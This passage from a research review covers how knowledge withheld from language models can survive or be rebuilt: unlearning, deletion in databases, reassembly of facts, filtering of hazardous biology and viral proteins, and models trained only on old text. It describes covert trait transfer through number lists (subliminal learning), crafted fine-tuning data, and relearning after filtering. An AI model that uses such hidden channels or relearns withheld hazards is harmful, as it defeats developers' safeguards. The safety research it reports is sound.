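If supporting facts restore a target, a natural remedy is to remove some of them too. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* by treating each deduction as a path. For example, a path from Ron Weasley to his father Arthur, and from Arthur to Ginny, implies that Ron and Ginny are siblings. The method searches the model for such paths and keeps those that support the target. It then removes the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks all of these paths, where a fact has more weight if the model is more confident of it. Although the general deletion problem is hard, a computer can find this set quickly because every deduction here is a simple chain.

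Wang and colleagues tested this on facts from the Harry Potter books with two models of about 30 billion parameters. The table gives their results for gradient ascent. Effectiveness measures how much the supporting paths weakened, where 1 means all of them broke. The next column gives the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

| Model and facts removed | Effectiveness | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
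|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B: target only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B: target and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B: target and cheapest cut | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Gemma4-31B: target only | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Gemma4-31B: target and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma4-31B: target and cheapest cut | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Gemma's perfect score is worthless because the model also failed every reasoning task and changed all its answers about nearby facts. The minimum cut avoided this damage but left many paths usable. On Qwen, the cut gave most of the benefit of removing everything but preserved only slightly more of the nearby knowledge.

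The method can cut only the paths it finds. It found at least one path for 93% of the targets on Gemma and 96% on Qwen. But on Gemma it kept 1,376 paths, while a search guided by a map of the facts in the books kept 2,794. The method was also less effective when more targets were removed at once. On Qwen, its average effectiveness over five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200, and developers who withhold a whole subject have far more than 200 facts to remove.

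### What the gaps reveal

Removing supporting facts can create a new problem, because the choice of what to remove may depend on the secret. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who wants a company to delete her salary band. The database also records her team, job title, level, manager and location. Her team and title together indicate her band, as does her level, and her manager indicates her level. To block these inferences, the company has to delete her level, her manager, and either her team or her title, so a request to delete one cell removes four.

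Suppose that team and title predict pay only for band B3 and above, and that the company deletes them only when they would reveal the band. Anyone who sees that her team and title are missing can conclude that she is probably in B3 or higher. The company could avoid this by deleting both cells for everyone who makes such a request, whatever they earn, but it would then lose data it could safely have kept.

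Published tables can reveal hidden figures in the same way. Suppose the hidden 7 in the first table were one company's sales, and the office's policy was to hide enough cells that the possible range extended at least 20% above and below the true figure. Cox shows that a reader who knows this policy can narrow the range. The totals allow values up to 17, but if the true figure were above 17/1.2, or about 14, the office would have hidden more cells. Cox therefore advises offices to keep the percentage secret.

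Gaps in a corpus can also reveal what was removed. If a company deletes every document that mentions Lyon in early March but has complete records for all other cities, a person looking through the retained data may guess where the directors met. Deleting a random selection of documents about other cities would disguise the gap, but it would also remove more useful text.

### Rules that are wrong, weak or missing

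Every guarantee of this kind depends on the list of rules. Chakraborty and colleagues make this explicit by dividing the leakage into two parts:

total leakage ≤ leakage through the listed rules + leakage through unlisted rules

Deleting enough data can reduce the first part to zero. Nobody can calculate the second without knowing the missing rules. The salary table contains some of these missing rules. Suppose the company deletes the employee's level, manager and title but keeps her team, which is enough to block the three listed rules. The other three people in her team all have the same manager, so a reader can infer hers, and from that her likely level and pay. Deleting her team as well doesn't help much, because a reader can infer it from her location, where everyone else is in the same team.

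Listed rules can also be unreliable. The rule that a husband's child is also his wife's child fails for stepchildren. In the salary table, three other people share the employee's team and title, but two are in band B4 and one is in B5, so team and title only narrow down the employee's band. A system that treats every rule as either certain or irrelevant deletes too much if it counts weak rules as certain, but if it ignores them, an attacker can combine several to make a good guess.

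The most thorough response is to list as many rules as possible, but the number of deletions can rise quickly. Suppose there are three separate ways to derive the target, and the developer blocks each one by removing a premise. If each of those premises can also be derived in three ways, the developer may have to delete 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 facts to protect one, even without going beyond these two levels. Overlaps between the derivations reduce the number, but Wu and colleagues found that a single family relationship could require more than ten deletions.

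The number of rules matters less than how much data they connect. Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies*, counted how many extra deletions each of five databases needed to protect one cell. A tax database with ten rules needed about 4 on average, while a database of orders and suppliers with six rules needed nearly 18.

These low figures depend on a modest guarantee that a reader can infer no more about the deleted value than they could before it entered the database. Suppose everyone in Irvine has one of two area codes. If the database already recorded that Alice lives in Irvine when it received her area code, deleting the code may leave a reader with the same two possibilities. Blocking the older inferences too required many more deletions in four of the five databases. In one, which held sensor readings from a university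 campus, the average rose from about 5 extra deletions to about 1,022, even when the researchers chose as few cells as they could. A developer withholding dangerous knowledge would usually want the stricter protection, because a user can exploit the remaining clues whether or not they are older than the deleted document.

The derivable set is also defined for a perfect reasoner that applies only the listed rules. A real model may miss a deduction that the rules allow, which would make some of the deletions unnecessary. It may also learn a rule from the corpus that the developer never thought of. A deletion set that is sufficient for one year's corpus may fail for the next, because a new document may supply a missing premise or new research may connect two facts that nobody had linked.

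## Text and facts reassembled from fragments

A model can sometimes recover a text or fact that no retained passage states and no known rule implies, because many passages each contain a little of it. Exact wording is the easiest case to study, since a researcher can search the whole corpus for a passage and delete it.

### Passages that survive deletion

In the deletion test described earlier, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. The model could complete 151,598 sequences of 50 tokens when given the first half of each. Before training a new model, they deleted these sequences from the text with one of four filters. The mildest filter removed only exact copies. The others removed any 50-token stretch that shared a shorter run of tokens with any of the sequences.

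| Shared run that triggered deletion | Share of corpus kept | Sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copy) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69% | 1.1% |

The strictest filter deleted almost a third of the corpus, because 151,598 sequences contain many common phrases. Protecting a single document this way would require deleting far less text. Larger models did not complete a larger share of their deleted sequences. With the strictest filter, the share fell from 1.8% for the smallest model to 1.0% for one with 2.8 billion parameters.

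Near-duplicates explain many of the completions. One deleted sequence quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, on the right to a speedy trial. The exact filter missed versions that left out a few words or changed a capital letter, so these stayed in the corpus. The researchers searched for close variants of a few randomly chosen sequences and found some for each one.

Other sequences came from templates. A genealogy website has a page for each surname, with the same questions about where the family came from and what its coat of arms looks like. The new model could complete the deleted text about the McSweeneys, presumably by putting the surname from the prompt into wording it had learned from other pages. After the strictest filter, most of the remaining sequences were predictable, such as the ten times table or an alphabetical list of American states.

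Few of these completions count as reconstruction, since near-duplicates are copies that the removal missed, and continuing the ten times table doesn't require the corpus. The surname pages come closer, because the model assembled a text that no longer existed in the corpus, but the only specific information in it came from the prompt.

One prompt was a numbered list of US presidents that gave Washington's term and the start of Adams's. Even after the strictest filter, the model added Jefferson and Madison with the correct dates, so it had probably learned the dates from passages that worded them differently. This is reconstruction, though of facts that are very easy to find. Liu and colleagues found no case of "creative generalization", meaning a completion that went beyond nearby texts and recognisable patterns.

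Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the test but removed only exact copies. They retrained OLMo-2, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, without 1,000 sequences that the original had memorised. The new model still completed 74.4% of them according to the main text, or "above 60%" according to the supplement. Many of the sequences were software licences and other standard text, which exist in numerous slightly different versions. The completion rate was therefore probably higher than in the earlier test because of the choice of passages, not because the model was better at reconstructing them.

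Someone can also deliberately build fine-tuning data that teaches a model a text without sharing any long run of tokens with it. Liu and colleagues did this, and models trained on their data could complete the chosen text word for word. Larger models generally did better. A developer who accepts data from outsiders therefore cannot determine what it will teach a model just by searching for matching wording.

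### Facts inferred from scattered evidence

To test whether a model can infer a fact not stated in its training data, researchers usually invent a label for something and give the model only indirect evidence about it. *Connecting the Dots*, the 2024 study in which a model identified Paris from distances, used five tasks of this kind. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5.

| Task | Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result |
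|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions from a numbered city to known cities | Which city it is | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but a weak signal in nearly every model |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name | The formula | Gave most of the simple formulas but struggled with harder ones |
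| Mixture of functions | Outputs of two functions with no names | Which two functions they are | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the correct values 80% probability on average |

For most questions, the researchers measured how often the trained model gave the same answer when they asked about a different label, and used that as the baseline. This accounts for random guessing, which would be right one time in 19 if the model always named one of the 19 functions it was trained on. It also accounts for answers the model tends to give anyway, such as a popular formula. A model without the extra training would be too easy to beat, because it often refuses to answer questions about "City 50337".

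The coin task shows how much evidence a model can combine. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence, and the training data gave the flips one at a time. Models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave a higher probability to the answer "80%" than models trained on the 70% coin. From these probabilities, the researchers could tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on.

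The models probably inferred the facts during training rather than when they answered. When the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that had not been trained on them, without letting it write out any reasoning, it did worse than the trained models on every task and essentially failed on three. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both.

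Results varied a lot with the training run and the wording of the question. The researchers thought that models of the time were unlikely to infer anything dangerous in this way. The tasks were also easier than real reconstruction. Each city had about 5,000 training examples, all about one subject and attached to one label. The models did badly in the mixture task, which had no labels. Evidence about a withheld fact would normally be rarer, less uniform and mixed with irrelevant text, although the researchers noted that the variety of an ordinary corpus might help.

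*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) looked for indirect evidence about grammar in ordinary text. The study removed all direct examples of a grammatical construction from the training data, estimated which remaining sentences had most influenced how well the model learned it, and removed the top 60,000. For all 15 constructions, this lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of comparable sentences chosen at random. A developer could use the same method to find material that a topic filter misses. It would probably work less well for a single fact, because almost any text contains evidence about grammar and much less contains evidence about a given fact.

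### Explaining an observation with an earlier fact

Abduction means choosing the explanation that best fits an observation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained. A model might reason this way from a description that a filter left in the corpus, even if the filter removed every example of the thing described.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether models could recognize three invented chatbots from descriptions in their training data. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on these descriptions, without any sample conversations. They then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one of these patterns, and asked the model its name.

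After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. But it already did this 49% of the time before seeing any replies, which accounts for much of that score. It could not identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini could not identify any of the three.

In a second experiment, which may matter more for filtering, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages on replies with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. The version that had learned Axolotl's description reached 50% after four stages, while a version without the description needed seven. Descriptions left in a corpus may therefore make a withheld behaviour quicker to teach later, though this result comes from one model and one unusual behaviour.

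### Joining two facts

To deduce where the directors met, a model has to combine two facts it may have learned separately: which hotel they met in and where that hotel is.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found that joining two learned facts is surprisingly hard for a model that has to answer immediately. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. To teach the models to join facts, they included questions that did so for 450 sets of facts. They then asked about 243 other sets. The models could recall the individual facts, and they usually found the birthplace of someone's spouse if they could first write down the spouse's name. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

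One possible reason is that a language model processes information through layers in a fixed order and seems to store each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. To answer at once, it has to identify Russ's wife, Hay, before it reaches the layers that store Hay's birthplace. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then processes "Hay" from the first layer again.

This cannot be the whole explanation. If facts had ended up in random layers, the order would have been right about half the time, and the models would have scored about 50%. Even when the researchers forced the facts into the right order by training different layers on each kind of fact, the models still scored close to chance.

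The models did succeed when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model can often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. In *Connecting the Dots*, models similarly gave 57% probability to the right typical food for a numbered city when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. A withheld fact is therefore easier to reconstruct if it is one step from something well known than if it depends on two obscure documents.

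With enough training, a model can learn to combine facts in new ways without writing out the intermediate steps. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented people connected by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". About 20,000 training questions were enough for the models to join two facts in new combinations. Joining three facts took about 200,000 questions, and four took 2 million.

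The number of possible combinations explains most of this growth. With 20 relations to choose from at each step, any one person is the start of 400 chains of two relations, 8,000 of three and 160,000 of four. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were enough even for chains of four. Teaching short chains first also reduced the practice needed, but longer chains still required much more. An ordinary corpus is unlikely to contain that much practice on a withheld subject.

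Newer models are better at combining facts they learned in pretraining. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested them with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without writing any reasoning. Anthropic's Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and the later Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

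Tests with real facts can overstate this ability. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" simply because her name often appears near that country's name. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

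A model's difficulty in answering immediately gives its developer little protection, because users can normally let it write out its steps first. Tests of a filtered model should allow this too, or they will miss facts that the model can work out in two steps.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. Other researchers have since repeated and disputed parts of this work. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and filter out every reply that contains anything else. They then train a "student", a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.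 In some cases, the student then answers "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

These lists contain no unwanted content for a filter to detect. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so a model trained only on filtered data could still learn something from an older model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject then tends to move the student's weights in the teacher's direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a more specific account, in which the instruction to love cats has almost the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers to the teacher's internal calculations, and the student learns to add a similar list.

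Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared origin makes the effect much stronger but is not essential. They used families of small models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in a control group, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. When both the weights and the order differed, 19% of students beat every control, and the median gain was 0.8 points. The strongest results between different models often came after long training that also made the students worse at language.

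It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on the training method and the prompt. In one test, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9%, when the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) was the same as in training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 13%. In their tests, the effect disappeared when training adjusted all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues did get the effect while adjusting all the weights.

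Scrambling the data is not a reliable defence either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher had used each number, 40–92% of the effect remained in one family of models and 5–36% in another.

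A preference is much easier to pass on than a withheld fact. The student has already learned what a cat is and only has to favour cats a little more, whereas a withheld fact may involve details it has never learned. The student may not even learn a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual experiments cannot distinguish a preference for owls from the concept of owls simply being more salient.

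The transfer is also imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can move further towards a related trait than towards the teacher's own. A teacher that prefers emerald might thus produce a student that prefers another colour. The student's taste would still be recognisably similar, but a password or date that is slightly wrong may be useless.

Some abilities do pass through unrelated data, including the ability to predict the outputs of a small random network, so facts might too. Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours. Until someone tests withheld facts directly, a developer can avoid the risk by using only filtered models to generate training data.

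## Removing hazardous biology from language and protein models

When researchers delete chess replies to check or facts about an invented family, they know exactly what is missing from the corpus. But nobody can list every document that helps teach hazardous biology, and testing a model on a truly dangerous task would itself be risky, so researchers rely on proxies. Some test knowledge that is harmless alone but closely related to hazardous knowledge. Others remove a harmless subject, such as medicine, and assume that a hazardous one would behave similarly.

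### Choosing which documents to delete

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens contained extra scientific text and question-and-answer examples. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so they saw some retained documents more than once.

Every document first went through a blocklist. To make it, the researchers had a language model pick out technical terms from papers on the proxy subject, then kept 6,178 that were fairly specific to it. A document with two or more of these terms counted as suspect. About 92% of documents passed this check, which takes very little compute because it only searches for words. In a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents. Harmless documents made up 42% to 56% of those it flagged, depending on the test set.

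The stricter version of the filter removed every document flagged by a blocklist. The milder version passed the flagged documents to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which cleared some of them. Most of the relevant training examples for the classifier were scientific papers, so the researchers added copies rewritten as lectures, exams and articles to help it recognise the subject in other styles. The blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents from the last phase of the main model's training, while the blocklist and classifier together removed 5%. Filtering increased the computation needed for training by less than 1%.

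The 98% figure may overstate how thorough the filter was. The blocklist had already flagged every web page in the test set, so the test could not measure how many relevant web pages the blocklist misses.

### Two versions of the same test

O'Brien and colleagues measured the proxy knowledge with a public four-option test, on which random guessing scores 25%. The original test has a serious weakness, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three larger language models each got more than half right when shown only the answer options. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three answered correctly this way, which left 868.

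They also made a 1,076-question version in which the model never sees the answer options together. They gave it the question, calculated the probability it assigned to each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. The table gives the scores and the recovery fractions calculated from them. The last column is the average score on four tests of general knowledge, language and common sense.

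| Filter in the main phase, then the last phase | Options visible | Recovery fraction | Options hidden | Recovery fraction | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 1 | 36.3% | 1 | 56.1% |
| Blocklist, then blocklist | 35.4% | 0.58 | 24.4% | −0.05 | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then both stages | 34.0% | 0.50 | 26.8% | 0.16 | 57.9% |
| Both stages, then both stages | 35.3% | 0.57 | 25.7% | 0.07 | 57.4% |
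| Both stages, then blocklist | 36.8% | 0.65 | 25.2% | 0.02 | 56.2% |

Filtering did little or no harm to the general scores. On the proxy subject, the same models seem to have kept more than half of the knowledge according to one version of the test and almost none according to the other. With about 900 questions, the sampling error of a score is roughly 1.6 percentage points, enough to explain most of the differences between filters but not the difference between the two versions.

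One likely explanation is that visible options help a model that knows only ordinary biology, because it can compare them and rule some out. The baseline of 25% may also be too low. Judging from their published scores, the three models that saw only the options still get 27%, 29% and 34% of the remaining 868 questions right. If 34% were the correct baseline, the recovery fractions in the third column would fall to between about 0.05 and 0.34. But 34% is probably too high, because those models are much larger and know a lot of biology, which helps them spot implausible answers. The true recovery on the visible-options test is therefore uncertain, but probably lower than the table shows.

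The filtered models might also have done badly because the filter had removed multiple-choice questions, so the models were less familiar with the format. To check this, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 more documents with multiple-choice questions, after applying the blocklist to those documents. The unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap stayed at almost ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it.

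The gap largely disappears when the information is in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions to ask with or without a passage containing the answer. With the passage, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard applied after pretraining, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It made the models worse at using the passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack the researchers tried.

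### Anthropic's filter

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Their filter covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, with and without the filter, and tested them with multiple-choice questions. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, with no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose.

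The company describes this as a 33% reduction relative to chance, which is the same as a recovery fraction of 0.67:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8/8.7 ≈ 0.67

Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the fraction could be from about 0.59 to 0.75. The questions came from the same family of tests that O'Brien and colleagues used, but apparently still included the easily guessed ones. Some of the remaining 5.8 points may therefore reflect good guessing.

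Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared six ways of detecting harmful documents, using test examples written by a language model. The best was a large model with written instructions about what counts as harmful. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a small, specially trained model and tried adding the large one as a second check. The second check made the filter worse, and models trained on the doubly checked data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial examples. A classifier's score on an artificial test set is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn from the filtered data.

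### Deleting words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford compared deleting whole documents with deleting individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, aiming to withhold medicine and keep the neighbouring subject of biology.

Their classifier looked at the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" can refer to an illness or a computer program. They then either removed the marked tokens only as training targets, leaving them in the text, or replaced them with a placeholder. An article about hydroponic farming could therefore lose a remark about foodborne illness and keep everything else.

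To compare token filtering with document filtering fairly, Rathi and Radford deleted between 3% and 50% of the tokens in the corpus and trained a 521-million-parameter model each time. When the two methods reduced medical ability equally, token filtering reduced biology ability less.

They expressed the effect of model size as a slowdown, which is the computing power used to train the filtered model divided by what an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 when placeholders replaced the tokens. Both figures rose with model size. Prediction error falls slowly as computing power grows, so even a moderate difference in error corresponds to a very large slowdown. The filtered models kept improving at medicine as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. This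 resembles the chess results, in which corpus support for replying to check fell as the models improved.

The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from two medical licensing or entrance exams. Rathi and Radford published these scores only as charts, which are not precise enough to calculate a recovery fraction. Token filtering also made correct open-ended answers to common health questions about 10 times rarer according to the paper's main text, or up to 20 times rarer according to a caption. Many of the answers were fluent but made no sense.

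The method depends heavily on accurate labels. When the researchers deliberately flipped some labels, even a small rise in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold so that the filter removed more text compensated for a poor classifier, but somewhat harmed the model's other learning. The researchers also warn that the trend with model size might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn from the few examples the filter misses. Nobody had yet tested this kind of filtering on models above about 7 billion parameters.

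As in chess, training on related material can also give a model part of the withheld knowledge. A passage about chemistry or statistics may make a model better at medicine even if the passage contains no medical words for the classifier to mark.

### Models that read proteins

Biologists write a protein as a sequence of letters, one for each amino acid. A protein language model is trained to fill in hidden letters, and in doing so it learns a good deal about which sequences make working proteins. Such models help design medicines, but they could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. The developers of two open models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, therefore left many viral sequences out of the training data.

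In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere tested how well this works. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The widest filter also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, so fewer near-duplicates remained.

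Filtering made models of every size worse at filling in hidden letters in viral proteins. On other proteins, the average prediction error changed by no more than 0.008 nats. The widest filter removed 4.8% of the corpus and raised the 650-million-parameter model's error on viral proteins by 0.161 nats. A much narrower filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the corpus, and raised that error by 0.102 nats.

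In a more practical test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. The score is the ranking's correlation with laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking. On viral proteins, the largest unfiltered model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest. Among models trained without viral proteins, the gain was 0.071, or 36% as much, though with only 31 viral data sets the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

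The 36% is the share of the improvement from greater size, not the recovery fraction. In one comparison, the largest model trained with the widest filter reached a correlation of 0.141 on viral proteins, and the published gap implies about 0.257 for the unfiltered model. With 0 as the baseline, the recovery fraction is 0.55. A model trained without viral proteins or their close relatives could still achieve about half of the unfiltered model's gain over guessing.

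The filtered model probably learned this from features all proteins share. Filtering did less damage to predictions of stability (whether a mutated protein keeps its shape) than to predictions of fitness (how well it does its job). The same chemistry holds any protein together, so a model can learn much of it from non-viral examples, but fitness depends more on what a particular virus needs.

Further training on permitted data can recover more of the withheld knowledge. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins, its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The same training also raised the unfiltered model's score to about 0.305, so the recovery fraction after equal training is 0.70.

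More encouragingly for developers, when the team removed only some viral families, performance on the other families hardly changed. The models mostly needed examples from a family to predict its proteins well, and data on other viruses helped little. Removing only the viral families of concern may therefore be enough to limit what a model can predict about them, at least in models of this kind.

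The averages hide large differences between virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for more than three quarters of the measured damage to letter prediction. The unfiltered model had predicted that family best, and it was the only one with a clear decline in the mutation test. Filtering made almost no difference for several others. The unfiltered model may have learned little about those families in the first place, so this does not show that the filtered model reconstructed what it had missed.

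The damage grew with model size, as it did in the medical experiments, because the unfiltered models improved faster. But a little further training on the removed kind of data restored the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues used the same design throughout and trained only one model of each kind, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

### Training against the withheld subject

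A model trained on filtered data can still learn about the withheld subject from the documents that remain. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to suppress this learning during training. They again used medicine, and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They removed the most medical 20% of the corpus and trained on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step of gradient ascent, the reversed training used in unlearning, on some of the removed documents.

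In the largest models, filtering alone raised the prediction error for correct answers to medical questions by 1.27, compared with no filtering. Adding suppression raised it by 4.09. Suppression raised the error on biology questions much less, from 0.44 above the unfiltered model's to 0.59 above it. The suppressed model then needed about 20 times as much medical training as the filtered model to match the unfiltered model's predictions of medical papers. At the smallest size, it needed only 3 times as much.

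Even the larger amount was only about 0.01% of the pretraining tokens. The high error is also hard to interpret, because gradient ascent can push a model past ignorance until it actively avoids correct answers. The extra error therefore does not measure how much medicine the retained documents had taught. Glarou and Jaggi do show that a developer can use the deleted documents to make a subject harder to relearn, instead of just discarding them.

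### What a proxy test can miss

A model can score low on a proxy test even if it has partly reconstructed the withheld knowledge. Suppose a filtered model assigns a probability of 40% to the correct answer and 45% to a wrong one. It scores zero on that question, like a model that has never encountered the subject, even though its second choice is correct. A model that knows one topic well but nothing about most others can also score near chance overall.

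The test format also affects the results. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no training as chat assistants, and the test scored their immediate choice of answer, so it would miss anything a model can work out only by writing down the steps.

In O'Brien and colleagues' study, the test and the filter were also unusually closely related. The blocklist came from a collection that included source papers for test questions, so the filter was especially likely to remove the knowledge the test covered. Related knowledge outside that collection could remain in the corpus without affecting the score.

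A model may also contain knowledge that does not appear in its answers. Scale, an AI data company that studied biology models such as Evo 2 with several universities and safety organisations, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's hidden layers.

Proxy tests can also overstate a model's capability. O'Brien and colleagues found that training their filtered models on deliberately false documents often raised their scores, probably because the models became better at guessing. A model that answers factual questions correctly may still be useless for practical work. Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody has yet established how scores like theirs relate to biological risk.

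### Whether a capability was ever learned

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out how developers should manage the risks of publishing a model's weights. The framework, from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, favours filtering data before training because "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user."

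This is true almost by definition, but it applies only if the model did not learn the capability. A developer who filters a corpus knows which documents are gone but has to infer what the model learned from the others. The recovery fractions of 0.5 to 0.67 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with a good deal of retained knowledge, even if guessing explains part of them. The protein models clearly learned something about viruses from proteins unrelated to viruses.

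A user with suitable data can also teach the model the capability for the first time instead of reactivating it, and the protein results suggest that this can take few resources. It is much harder without such data, so filtering helps most against people who lack it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models withstood more than ten times as much further training on the withheld subject as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. High-quality data on a truly hazardous subject may be hard to obtain, as they point out, but for viral proteins it is mostly public.

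Tse and colleagues acknowledge that filtering has limits and recommend combining it with other safeguards, partly because researchers do not yet know which training content leads to which capabilities.

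## Models trained only on old text

Ending a training corpus at a certain date withholds everything discovered later, without the experimenter having to list the documents that teach a subject, as developers do when they filter out hazardous biology. The experimenter can then check the model's answers against the later discoveries, which people made after reading much the same texts. According to *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed giving an AI system all the knowledge that existed before 1911 and testing whether it could produce general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

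Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1911 does not work well. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that later knowledge still gets into the answers, especially when it is indirectly related to the question. Researchers therefore train new models on old text alone.

### Talkie, a model that stops in 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

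They first measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a *New York Times* feature. Surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that talkie gave to a description's wording, divided by the description's length in bytes (roughly, characters). Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

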